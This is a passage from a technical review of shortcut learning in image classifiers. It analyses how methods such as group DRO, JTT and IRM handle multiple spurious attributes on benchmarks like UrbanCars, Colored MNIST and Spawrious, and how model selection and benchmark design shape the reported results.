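Accuracy stays above 80% when one attribute is misleading but drops far below chance when both are. The additive and multiplicative rules predict about 70% for the last row, so the combined loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses, as in the majority vote of three cues.

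The training counts may explain this. A classifier could follow the background and the object when they agree, and look at the car only when they disagree. It would misclassify 20 of the 8,000 training images and need to recognise the car in only 760. This rule would get every image in the last row wrong. The real network trained with ERM does somewhat better, at 28.4%.

### Equally predictive cues, learned at different times

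Both attributes match the label equally often, so that frequency can't explain any difference in how quickly a network learns them. Li and colleagues compared the validation-set predictions of a network trained with ERM with the car, the background and the object. A cue the network ignored would agree with its predictions about 50% of the time. After one epoch, agreement was 82.6% for the background and 60.6% for the object. After two epochs, agreement with the background had fallen to 71.2% and agreement with the object had risen to about 71%.

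This order fits gradient starvation. Once the network has learned the background, the images that contradict the background dominate the gradient, and the object matches the label in 95% of those. The background may come first because it fills more of the picture. The car's bounding box takes up a quarter of the image and the object's bounding box takes up a sixteenth, which leaves at least two thirds for the background. Li and colleagues did not vary these sizes, so this is only a plausible explanation.

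### Methods that narrow one gap and widen another

Li and colleagues then trained the same network with methods meant to improve robustness. Negative numbers in the table are drops from in-distribution accuracy.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
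| LfF | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, after 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, after 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, after 1 epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, after 2 epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| gDRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| gDRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| DI, background labels | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
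| SUBG, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. LfF, JTT and EIIL use no attribute labels and infer the shortcut from how a network behaves during training. gDRO, DI and SUBG use labels for one attribute. gDRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, DI trains a separate classifier for each attribute value, and SUBG discards images until all groups are the same size.

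The paired rows for JTT and EIIL differ only in when each method uses the partly trained ERM model. After one epoch, that model relies mainly on the background, and both methods narrow the background gap but widen the object gap. After two epochs, it relies more on the object, and the effects on the two gaps reverse.

Some smaller differences that Li and colleagues count as amplification are not convincing. For example, they list Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, because its background gap is 15.8 points rather than 15.3. The test set has 500 images, about 125 for each combination of common and uncommon attributes, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by about 0.8 points. The large changes in the table are well beyond this.

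### Why the other gap widens

The simplest explanation is that the remaining shortcut still lowers the training loss. Balancing the background makes it useless for predicting the label, but the object still matches the label 95% of the time. Balancing methods emphasise images with an uncommon background, and 380 of these 400 images have a common object. A network can fit most of them by learning the object, and because the background no longer reduces the loss, training puts more weight on the object.

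The object gap can also widen without any change in that weight. Suppose that a network recognises the car correctly 90% of the time, which is worth 2.20 in log-odds, and gives the background and the object 2.94 each. If only the object is misleading, the background cancels it and the prediction depends on the car, so accuracy is 90%. If the network then stops using the background but keeps its other weights, the misleading object always outweighs the car, and accuracy falls to zero.

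Li and colleagues' object gap includes this second effect because it uses images whose background is common and therefore helpful. In the ERM model, an uncommon object lowers accuracy by about 13 points when the background is common and 54 points when it is uncommon. The average of these two drops does not depend on whether the background is helpful. The table below compares this average with the published gap for the shortcut that each method made worse.

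| Method | Shortcut with the wider gap | Published gap, ERM → method | Average effect, ERM → method (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | Background | 15.3 → 45.0 | 37 → 65 |
| SUBG, object labels | Background | 15.4 → 60.2 | 37 → 64 |
| gDRO, background labels | Object | 11.3 → 26.9 | 33 → 40 |
| EIIL, after 1 epoch | Object | 11.2 → 24.7 | 33 → 34 |
| DI, background labels | Object | 11.3 → 27.0 | 33 → 28 |
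| CF+F | Background | 15.3 → 16.0 | 37 → 18 |

(The ERM gaps vary slightly because Li and colleagues selected the models with different validation labels. CF+F alters the shortcut cues in the training images.)

CutMix and SUBG clearly strengthened the other shortcut. The increase with gDRO was smaller, and differences of a few points are uncertain because the test groups are small. EIIL left the object's average effect almost unchanged, and CF+F halved the background's average effect, although the published background gap grew slightly. For EIIL and CF+F, the loss of a helpful cue explains the wider gap better than greater reliance on the remaining cue does.

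That distinction matters less when the test images have reliable backgrounds and unusual objects. On those images, DI is less accurate than ERM, at about 68% compared with 86%. When both attributes may be misleading, DI is much more accurate, at about 70% compared with 29%. CutMix is the only method in the main table that widened the combined gap.

SUBG's result may also reflect a lack of data. Balancing the groups defined by car and object leaves about 800 of the 8,000 training images, and only about 40 of those have an uncommon background. That is a tenth as many as in the full training set, so the network has fewer counterexamples to learn that the background is unreliable.

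### When removing one shortcut should not strengthen another

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another only if the second still predicts the label after the method has dealt with the first. That is no longer true if the method balances both attributes. Given labels for both, DI had gaps of only 2.2 and 1.0 points, and no combined gap. gDRO also narrowed all three gaps, to 10.9, 3.6 and 16.4 points. However, in-distribution accuracy fell to 89.0% with DI and 71.1% with SUBG. SUBG's fell because cutting all eight groups to the size of the smallest leaves only about 80 images.

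Removing one shortcut should also fail to strengthen the other if the two nearly always occur together. If every urban background came with an urban object, balancing the backgrounds would balance the objects as well. UrbanCars rules this out by making background and object independent given the label. Finally, the second shortcut helps a network little if it can already fit the images from the core feature, unless one of the two skews is present.

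Some methods in the benchmark reduced reliance on one or both shortcuts without increasing reliance on either. Mixup slightly narrowed the background, object and combined gaps. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation, reduced the object gap to 3.6 points and the combined gap to 36.1, while the background gap stayed at 15.0. Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, reduced all three gaps to below 6 points.

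### A watermark shortcut in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. To test whether models use the watermark, they overlaid a semi-transparent line of Chinese text on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W.

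Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models Li and colleagues tested. The largest drop was 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, for an ordinary ResNet-50. The average depends on the choice of models. Seven of the 19 listed are ResNet-50 networks, which lost about 19 points on average, while the other 12 lost about 6. The drop also depends on the text. They tried seven versions of it on the ResNet-50 and kept the one with the largest effect. English text lowered that model's accuracy by only about 6 points.

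Some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with cartons, because the watermark text covers part of each picture. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. The carton images give clearer evidence of a shortcut. Accuracy on them rose by an average of 26.7 points when the watermark was added (coincidentally the same figure as the largest overall drop), and covering part of a picture would not normally make it easier to recognise.

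The evidence that removing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. Altering the textures of the training images reduced reliance on texture, but the accuracy gain from adding a watermark to carton images rose from 30 to 36 points. Altering the backgrounds had the same side effect. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a change of 6 points is three images. Training with watermarked images cut the overall drop in accuracy caused by watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points and left reliance on texture and background almost unchanged.

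Li and colleagues report that nearly every existing method made at least one of their five ImageNet measures worse. Even a method with no effect would appear to worsen at least one measure about 97% of the time if the measures varied independently at random.

### Correcting one shortcut in a trained network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, looked for a similar effect without retraining the classifier. They took a network trained on UrbanCars, kept its weights fixed and added a module that replaces the internal signals at the location of one cue with an estimate of what they would be if the cue were absent. They measured success by a normalised residual:

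residual = distance(corrected prediction, cue-free prediction) / distance(original prediction, cue-free prediction)

The cue-free prediction is the network's output for a version of the image without that cue. A residual of 0 means the corrected prediction matches this output, and 1 means the prediction is as far from it as before the correction.

Correcting the background reduced its average residual from 1.00 to 0.16 but raised the object's to 1.05. Correcting the object reduced its residual to 0.20 but raised the background's to 1.04. Wang and Lu count a case as cross-cue amplification if correcting one cue raises the other's residual by more than 0.05. This happened in 11.8% of the single-cue cases on UrbanCars, where a case is one image paired with one corrected cue, so the same image can count twice.

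Because the weights were fixed, the network cannot have learned to use the other cue more. Some of the increase may come from how the residual is defined. The reference for the object is an image without the object but with its original background, so removing the background's influence can move the prediction away from that reference even if the object matters as much as before. Random variation would also push some cases over a threshold as low as 0.05.

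Whatever its cause, the effect was small compared with the benefit. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 68.1% when Wang and Lu corrected only the background, and to 65.8% when they corrected only the object. Correcting the background and then the object raised it to 80.1%.

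## How benchmark design shapes the result

### Which correlation the test set has

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a software library that runs many training methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. One of these is Colored MNIST. The original experiments tested only on the environment with reversed colours, but DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn and trains on the other two. The choice of environment changes ERM's score by 63 points:

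| Colour agrees with label in test environment | Colour agrees with label in training data (calculated) | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 85% | 10.0% |

In the first two rows, colour is associated with opposite labels in the two training environments. It barely predicts the label when the environments are pooled, so the network learns shape and comes close to the 75% ceiling. In the last row, colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but the association reverses at test time. DomainBed reports the average of the three rows, 52.0%, as its summary for ERM, which looks like chance performance even though no environment has a score near 50%.

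A test set can also change a correlation only partly. If colour agreed with the label for 70% of the test images, the mixture formula would give 0.75 − 0.05m. A network that used only colour would score 70% and one that used only shape 75%, so the test would hardly reveal which cue the network had learned.

### Label noise

The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST makes colour a better predictor than shape. Kaur and colleagues added only 5% label noise to Small NORB, so a model that recognised every toy's shape perfectly would be right about 95% of the time. If the training correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 between lighting and category are rates of agreement, lighting is right 92.5% of the time on average, slightly less often than shape. ERM's reliance on lighting would then have to come from how easily networks learn it, or from the skews described earlier. The two datasets, which appear side by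 side in one table, would then be testing different causes of shortcut learning.

Label noise can also distort the groups that some methods depend on. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* that training methods that focus on the worst group are sensitive to even a small fraction of wrong labels. The group sizes in Waterbirds show why this is plausible. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land were mislabelled as waterbirds, 35 of them would join the 56 waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and make up more than a third of it.

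### Spurious attributes that correlate with each other

In the majority-vote example above, the two spurious attributes were independent given the label, and accuracy fell to 14.5% when both reversed.

If the two attributes are always both right or both wrong in training, the second adds no information, and together they are worth 0.85 in log-odds instead of 1.69. Shape is worth 1.10, so the best training rule follows shape on every image and scores 75% even when both attributes reverse. Each attribute still predicts the label as well as before, so for an ideal classifier, the correlation between them accounts for a difference of about 60 points. A real network might still rely on the attributes if they were easier to learn.

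Such a correlation also affects the control conditions. If two attributes always go together in training, a test image in which only one is misleading shows a combination absent from the training data. Part of the loss of accuracy may come from that novelty. UrbanCars avoids this problem because its background and object are independent given the type of car.

### More classes and many-to-many links

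Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built Spawrious, a dataset of images showing four dog breeds against six kinds of background. They wanted more than two classes so that fewer answers would be right by chance. A text-to-image model generated the pictures, and an image-captioning model helped to remove those without a recognisable dog. Background is the only spurious attribute, so Spawrious does not contain a combined shift like the one in Col+Rot-MNIST. It does add a more complicated link between background and breed.

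In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. In one split, 97% of bulldogs appear in a desert in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest are on a beach, a background that all breeds share. The test bulldogs all stand on dirt, which appeared only with Labradors in training.

In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. One split puts bulldogs and dachshunds in deserts and mountains, and Labradors and corgis on dirt and in jungles. The two pairs swap backgrounds in the test set. No background identifies a single breed across both training environments, but each one narrows the choice to the right pair. A network could choose the pair by background and then tell the two breeds apart by their appearance, which would give it perfect accuracy in training and zero accuracy on the test set.

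That strategy is hard to detect from the training data. In the one-to-one version, the share of typical backgrounds differs between the training environments, and a method such as IRM can use this difference to infer that background is unreliable. In the many-to-many version, the link between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds holds for every image in both environments, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the link could fail to hold elsewhere.

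Lynch and colleagues made an easy, a medium and a hard split of each version. These are the scores for ERM with a pretrained ResNet-18:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| Many-to-many | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |

All the scores are well above the 25% expected by chance, even though the background almost never indicates the right breed in the test sets. If decisions based on appearance were right 90% of the time, a score of 47.0% would mean that about 48% of decisions were based on the background. With two classes and a fully reversed correlation, the same reliance on background would also give 47%, but that would be below the 50% expected by chance.

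Lynch and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels according to how well ERM did, and offer no theoretical reason for the differences. ERM's low scores on the hard splits are therefore partly a result of how they chose the splits, which may also exaggerate the advantage of other methods over ERM. In the medium one-to-one split, the test corgis stand in snow, which appears in none of that split's training images, so the split combines misleading backgrounds with an unseen one.

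### Average or worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy exposes failures that the average hides, but it can also make a poor model look good. Joshi and colleagues trained several methods on Waterbirds, starting either from a network pretrained on other images or from random weights:

| Method | Pretrained: worst group | Pretrained: average | From scratch: worst group | From scratch: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
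| ERM | 65.7% | 97.3% | 12.8% | 88.5% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 90.6% | 15.7% | 85.7% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 94.2% | 45.5% | 51.1% |
| gDRO | 85.7% | 94.3% | 50.7% | 65.1% |
| Coin flips (calculated) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When trained from scratch, gDRO beats ERM by 38 points on worst-group accuracy, but random guessing would do about as well. gDRO's average accuracy of 65.1% shows that it learned something, while EIIL's average is almost at chance. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would make both methods look like large improvements.

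Pretraining also changes how methods rank. JTT and EIIL are almost equal with a pretrained network and 30 points apart without one. Joshi and colleagues argue that pretraining makes the results hard to interpret, because a method may only be giving more weight to core features that the network had already learned in pretraining.

### Choosing the model

Researchers usually train many networks with different hyperparameters and report the one that does best on a validation set. When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, it is unclear where the validation images should come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

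- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a network without one of the training environments, tests it on that environment, and repeats this for each of them. The hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy win, and a final network trains on all the training environments.
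- **Test-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on images drawn from the test distribution.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and repeated the whole procedure three times. When settings were chosen using data from the test domain, only the network at the end of each training run was considered, to limit how much information about the test set could leak into the choice. The paper rejects choosing settings this way as a valid benchmarking method, because a real user would not have the test data.

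On the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, the choice of rule matters more than the choice of method:

| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| CDANN | 10.4% | 11.8% | 40.5% |
| MMD | 10.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |

MMD makes the network's representations of different environments statistically similar. The training-domain and test-domain columns report results for networks selected from the same 20 per method. IRM's search had produced a network that mostly used shape. Such a network can score at most 75% on images from the training environments, while one that follows colour scores 85%, so training-domain validation doesn't select it. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) likewise found that on Colored MNIST, networks with higher validation accuracy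 tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted data.

The choice of validation data mattered much less on DomainBed's other six datasets, where switching from training-domain to test-domain validation changed ERM's average score by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

### Two sets of scores for Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, Kaur and colleagues' ERM score is about 14 points higher than the original result, and their IRM score is about 17 points lower. All four scores depend on test data for model selection. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that model selection on Colored MNIST has used the test environment, and Kaur and colleagues describe their own test-domain validation as consistent with earlier work.

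| Experiment | Network | Search | Selection | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fully connected | 50 trials | Used test environment | 17.1% | 66.9% |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Small convolutional | 20 trials | Test-domain, no early stopping | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Kaur and colleagues | Two-layer, fully connected | 20 trials | Test-domain, no early stopping | 30.9% | 50.0% |

The selection procedure is a likely explanation for the 30.9% accuracy of Kaur and colleagues' ERM networks. Choosing the best of 20 networks by test accuracy gave about 30% in both of the later experiments, despite their different networks. Choosing by training-domain accuracy from the same kind of search gave 10.0%. The 30.9% is therefore not good evidence that Kaur and colleagues' networks had learned more about shape than ERM networks usually do.

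The selection rule cannot explain the difference for IRM, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 65.2% with the same rule and the same number of trials. Using a simple network cannot explain it either, because the original experiments also used one. The remaining possible causes are the range of hyperparameters, the length of training, or some other implementation detail, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

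### How test-domain validation can select a constant predictor

As noted above, a network that gives the same answer for every image scores about 50% on Colored MNIST. The table compares it with three other networks, using the mixture formula:

| Network | Training environments | Reversed colours | Colours unrelated to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% | 50% |
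| 69% colour, 31% shape | 82% | 30% | 58% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Test-domain validation selects the network with the highest score in the second column. That is a network that relies mainly on shape, if the search has found one. Otherwise it is the constant network, which scores 50%, while a network that bases almost a third of its decisions on shape scores only 30%. The method can therefore favour a network that ignores the misleading cue, even if it also ignores the useful one.

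IRM can easily produce networks that give the same output for every input. If every output is zero, scaling the outputs does not change the loss, so the penalty is zero. The classification loss would ordinarily push the network away from this solution, but that push may be too weak when the penalty weight is large enough. This would account for Kaur and colleagues' 50.0% ± 0.1 for IRM. A network that ignored colour and used shape should score closer to 75%.

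DomainBed's other results support this explanation. When the test environment has 90% agreement between colour and label, leave-one-domain-out validation trains on the 80% environment and validates on the 10% one, then does the reverse. A network that follows colour scores 10% in one direction and 20% in the other, so a constant network scores much better, at about 50%. Under this rule, CDANN scored 50.5% ± 0.0 on the 90% environment and 49.4% ± 0.0 on the 80% one. These scores almost exactly match those of constant answers. Just over 51% of MNIST's digits are between 0 and 4, so after the label noise, always answering "low" is right about 50.5% of the time and always answering "high" about 49.5%. With training-domain validation, CDANN reached 72.2% and 73.2%.

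If a paper reported what share of the test images its network labels "high", readers could tell whether the network scored 50% by mixing colour and shape or by giving every image the same label. The share would be about 50% in the first case and either 0% or 100% in the second.

### Other selection rules

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* proposes a separate validation environment in which the spurious correlation lies between those of the training and test environments. The last column of the table above shows why this helps. When colour is unrelated to the label, a constant network scores no better than one that uses only colour, and any useful reliance on shape raises the score. However, someone must know which attribute is spurious and collect or construct images in which its correlation is weaker.

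Other selection rules use only the training environments. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* measured how much a network's features vary between environments and found that less variation was associated with higher accuracy on shifted Colored MNIST. Variation cannot be the only criterion, because a network that produces the same features for every input has none. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) chose the network that minimised a separate objective instead of the one with the highest validation accuracy. Across 12 training methods, this consistently selected better networks on Colored MNIST.

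Model selection can also differ within a paper. On the digits and toys, Kaur and colleagues trained every network for a fixed number of steps. On Waterbirds, they used validation data to decide when to stop, so those scores depend on more information about the test distribution.

### Rotation as the target

*Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. One of its datasets contains rotated digits on coloured backgrounds. The target is the rotation angle, which is a nuisance in Col+Rot-MNIST, and the spurious attribute is the background colour. In training, each colour appears mostly with one range of angles, while the test set contains all combinations of colour and angle equally often.

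To compare regression with classification, Xu and colleagues built two tasks, classifying digits and predicting the angle of a rotated "2", with the same links between three colours and the target. In classification, errors were nearly all-or-nothing, and the network usually failed when a digit appeared on a colour rarely paired with it in training. In regression, the error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the range usual for that colour. They also found that groups with few training images did not always have large errors, so counting the images in each group would not have predicted where the model failed.

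Regression has no chance accuracy, but a constant prediction can serve as the baseline. A model that relies on a shortcut can do worse than this baseline even when the correlation disappears without reversing. In classification with equally frequent classes, the same change would leave a model that uses only the shortcut exactly at chance. Suppose that angles range evenly from 0° to 90° and that, in training, each of three colours indicates a 30° range. A model that uses only colour predicts 15°, 45° or 75°. Its average error is 7.5° in training and 29.2° when colour and angle are unrelated, compared with 22.5° for always predicting 45°.

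### Benchmarks that disagree

Benchmarks for spurious correlations can rank the same methods in very different orders, which suggests that they do not measure the same ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains a model's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied between methods by about as much on both datasets, so the disagreement is not explained by one dataset being too easy to separate the methods.

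Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they train one network with ERM and another that gives more weight to images from small groups, and calculate

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group labels | ERM network) ]

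A large K means that reweighting makes the worst group's correct labels much more probable, which suggests that the group was hard because of the spurious correlation.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

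(The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.) ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition against different backgrounds, fails all three requirements. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so the ERM network explains its worst group better than the reweighted one. Methods that counter a spurious correlation have little to correct there, so their ranking unsurprisingly differs from the one on Waterbirds.

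The agreement requirement is the weakest of the three. It compares each benchmark with only a few others, and benchmarks that share a flaw could agree because of it. K also depends on accurate attribute labels. Still, Bell and colleagues sensibly advise choosing a method for a new dataset by its results on the benchmark with the most similar K, rather than by its average over all the benchmarks.

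DomainBed and Spawrious also give different results for MMD and ERM. With training-domain validation, MMD averaged 66.8% and ERM 67.0% over DomainBed's seven datasets. On Spawrious, DomainBed's implementation of MMD averaged 71.9% with a ResNet-18, almost nine points more than ERM. The conclusion that careful ERM is as good as any alternative therefore holds for DomainBed's datasets but not for Spawrious.

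### A design that could identify an interaction

The four scores needed to detect an interaction between two shifts (no shift, each shift alone, both shifts) should come from the same trained network. UrbanCars meets this condition because its test set includes images in which neither, one or both attributes are misleading. The published results for Col+Rot-MNIST do not meet it, which could change the conclusion about whether the shifts interact.

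ERM's losses on Col+Rot-MNIST appeared to overlap by 7.4 points. But the rotation-only network trained on greyscale digits and had to use shape for every decision, so it felt the full effect of the new angle. The colour network used shape for only about a third of its decisions. With one network in all four conditions, the mixture formula predicts these scores:

| Condition | Network that follows colour for 68% of decisions | Constant network | Higher of the two |
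|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 81.8% | 50% | 81.8% |
| New angle | 77.6% | 50% | 77.6% |
| Colours reversed | 30.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 26.7% | 50% | 50% |

For the network that partly follows colour, the new angle lowers the score by 4.2 points whether or not the colours reverse. The loss from both shifts together therefore equals the sum of the separate losses, and the apparent overlap disappears. That overlap may have come from comparing different networks.

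In the last column, test-domain validation chooses a network separately for each condition. The new angle still lowers the score by 4.2 points with the original colours but has no effect once the colours are reversed. Neither network alone shows this pattern, in which the harder shift seems to dominate. The experimenter should therefore choose the network once, using validation data from outside the shifted conditions, and keep it unchanged.

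The experiment also needs enough repetitions. The interaction on the additive scale combines four scores, so if each had an independent standard error of 1.3 points, as ERM's combined score did, the interaction would have a standard error of 2.6. An interaction of less than about five points could easily be due to chance. Using the same digits in all four conditions would remove some of this variation, because a digit that is hard to read affects every score. The experimenter can then calculate the interaction separately for each trained network and report how much it varies between training runs.

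## Methods that use attribute labels and causal knowledge

Some datasets record spurious attributes, such as the colour of a digit or the year of a satellite image, alongside the class labels. Developers can use these records to train a model to do better on the group where it does worst, or to penalise a model whose internal representation varies with an attribute. To choose the right penalty, they also need to know why the attribute correlates with the label.

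### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO, listed as gDRO in earlier tables) replaces ERM's average loss with the highest average loss of any group:

minimise over f: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), summed over the n_g images in group g

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that updates a weight for each group during training. A group's weight increases when its loss is high, and a larger weight makes each of the group's images change the network more.

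A large network can defeat this objective by memorising the training images. Once its loss is close to zero in every group, including the rare ones, there is no worst group left to correct, although it may still fail on new images from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the training data, using either a strong penalty on large weights or only one epoch of training. These are their worst-group test accuracies (on CelebA the label is hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender):

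| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Limiting how closely a network can fit the training data lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy, because accuracy falls first on the rare images. Group DRO loses some accuracy on the common images instead.

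Even with the strong penalty, group DRO still overfitted small groups. On Waterbirds, it was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups more weight in training by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider hyperparameter search, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for fixed weights that count all groups equally.

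### How groups shrink

Suppose a two-class dataset has K spurious attributes, each of which agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. The images in which every attribute disagrees with the label are the ones that best separate the core feature from the shortcuts. Their share is 0.05 to the power K:

| Spurious attributes | Groups | All attributes disagree | Out of 8,000 images |
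|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 1 |

The last column covers both classes. With three attributes, at least one class would probably have no such image, and group DRO can't give weight to an empty group. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. A dataset with three attributes would need about 900,000 images for each of its smallest groups to have that many on average.

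Giving more weight to a group with only ten images doesn't show the model any more examples of how that group can look. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes this criticism of group-based methods and adds that they scale badly to more than one spurious correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than DFR, but suggests that scarce minority images may limit how well group DRO can generalise. These methods also need attribute labels, which *FairDropout* (2025) describes as prohibitively costly for large datasets because labelling takes task-specific expertise.

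The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent given the label. If two attributes always disagree with the label on the same images, those images still make up 5% of the data, but the groups in which only one attribute disagrees are empty. It is then impossible to tell from the data which of the two a model relies on.

Group DRO can be trained for several attributes at once, although *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) states that neither it nor DFR can. On UrbanCars, group DRO with labels for both background and object narrowed all three accuracy gaps. Sagawa and colleagues also trained it on CelebA with 64 groups, formed from hair colour, wearing lipstick (a related attribute that replaced gender) and four distractors such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups, defined by hair colour and gender, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used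 gender in place of the other five attributes and 37.8% for ERM.

The 64-group result shows that group DRO still works with superfluous attributes and an inexact substitute for the right one. It is weaker evidence about how the method handles several shortcuts at once, because the distractors were chosen for not being spurious. The average group was also large, at about 2,500 of CelebA's 162,770 training images.

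### How many environments IRM needs

IRM needs only a division of the data into environments, not labels for each attribute, but it runs into a different limit as the number of spurious attributes grows. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which each image is generated from some core dimensions and d spurious ones. Within each class, each dimension follows a normal distribution, and the means differ between environments only for the spurious dimensions.

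If the input is a linear mixture of these dimensions and each environment supplies unlimited data, the best solution to IRM's original objective uses only core features if and only if there are more than d training environments. This result also needs mild conditions that rule out special coincidences between environments. With d environments or fewer, some solution that uses spurious dimensions satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss than any solution that uses only core features.

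For example, suppose there are two spurious dimensions, colour and background, with the same spread in every environment. For images labelled "high", their averages are 2 and 1 in the first training environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Neither dimension has a stable link with the label, but their sum averages 3 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum therefore has the same optimal weight in both, which is all that IRM requires. In a test environment with averages of −2 and −1, the sum would point to the wrong label. Adding a third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would rule out this classifier, because no combination of the two dimensions has the same non-zero average in all three environments.

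Colored MNIST has two training environments and one binary spurious attribute, so IRM's success there is consistent with the theorem. K attributes that each take up one dimension would require at least K + 1 environments, a number that grows slowly compared with how fast the groups shrink as attributes are added. But the theorem's dimensions are directions in which images vary and need not correspond to named attributes, so a single attribute, such as the background of a photograph, could easily take up hundreds of them.

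Arjovsky and colleagues had already derived a sufficient number of environments without assuming normal distributions. Fewer environments are enough when the representation has a higher rank, meaning it keeps more independent dimensions of the input. Rosenfeld and colleagues summarise the number as roughly d_x − r + d_x/r, where d_x is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation. A Colored MNIST image has 392 input values, so about 420 environments would be enough for a representation of rank 10.

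Real images are not linear mixtures, and the non-linear result is less encouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores spurious features on nearly all the training data, so its IRM penalty is tiny, but that behaves like an ERM classifier on test data far enough from every training environment. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets almost every answer wrong. The construction proves that such classifiers exist and score well on the IRM objective, but not that gradient descent finds them.

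### Four ways an attribute can relate to the label

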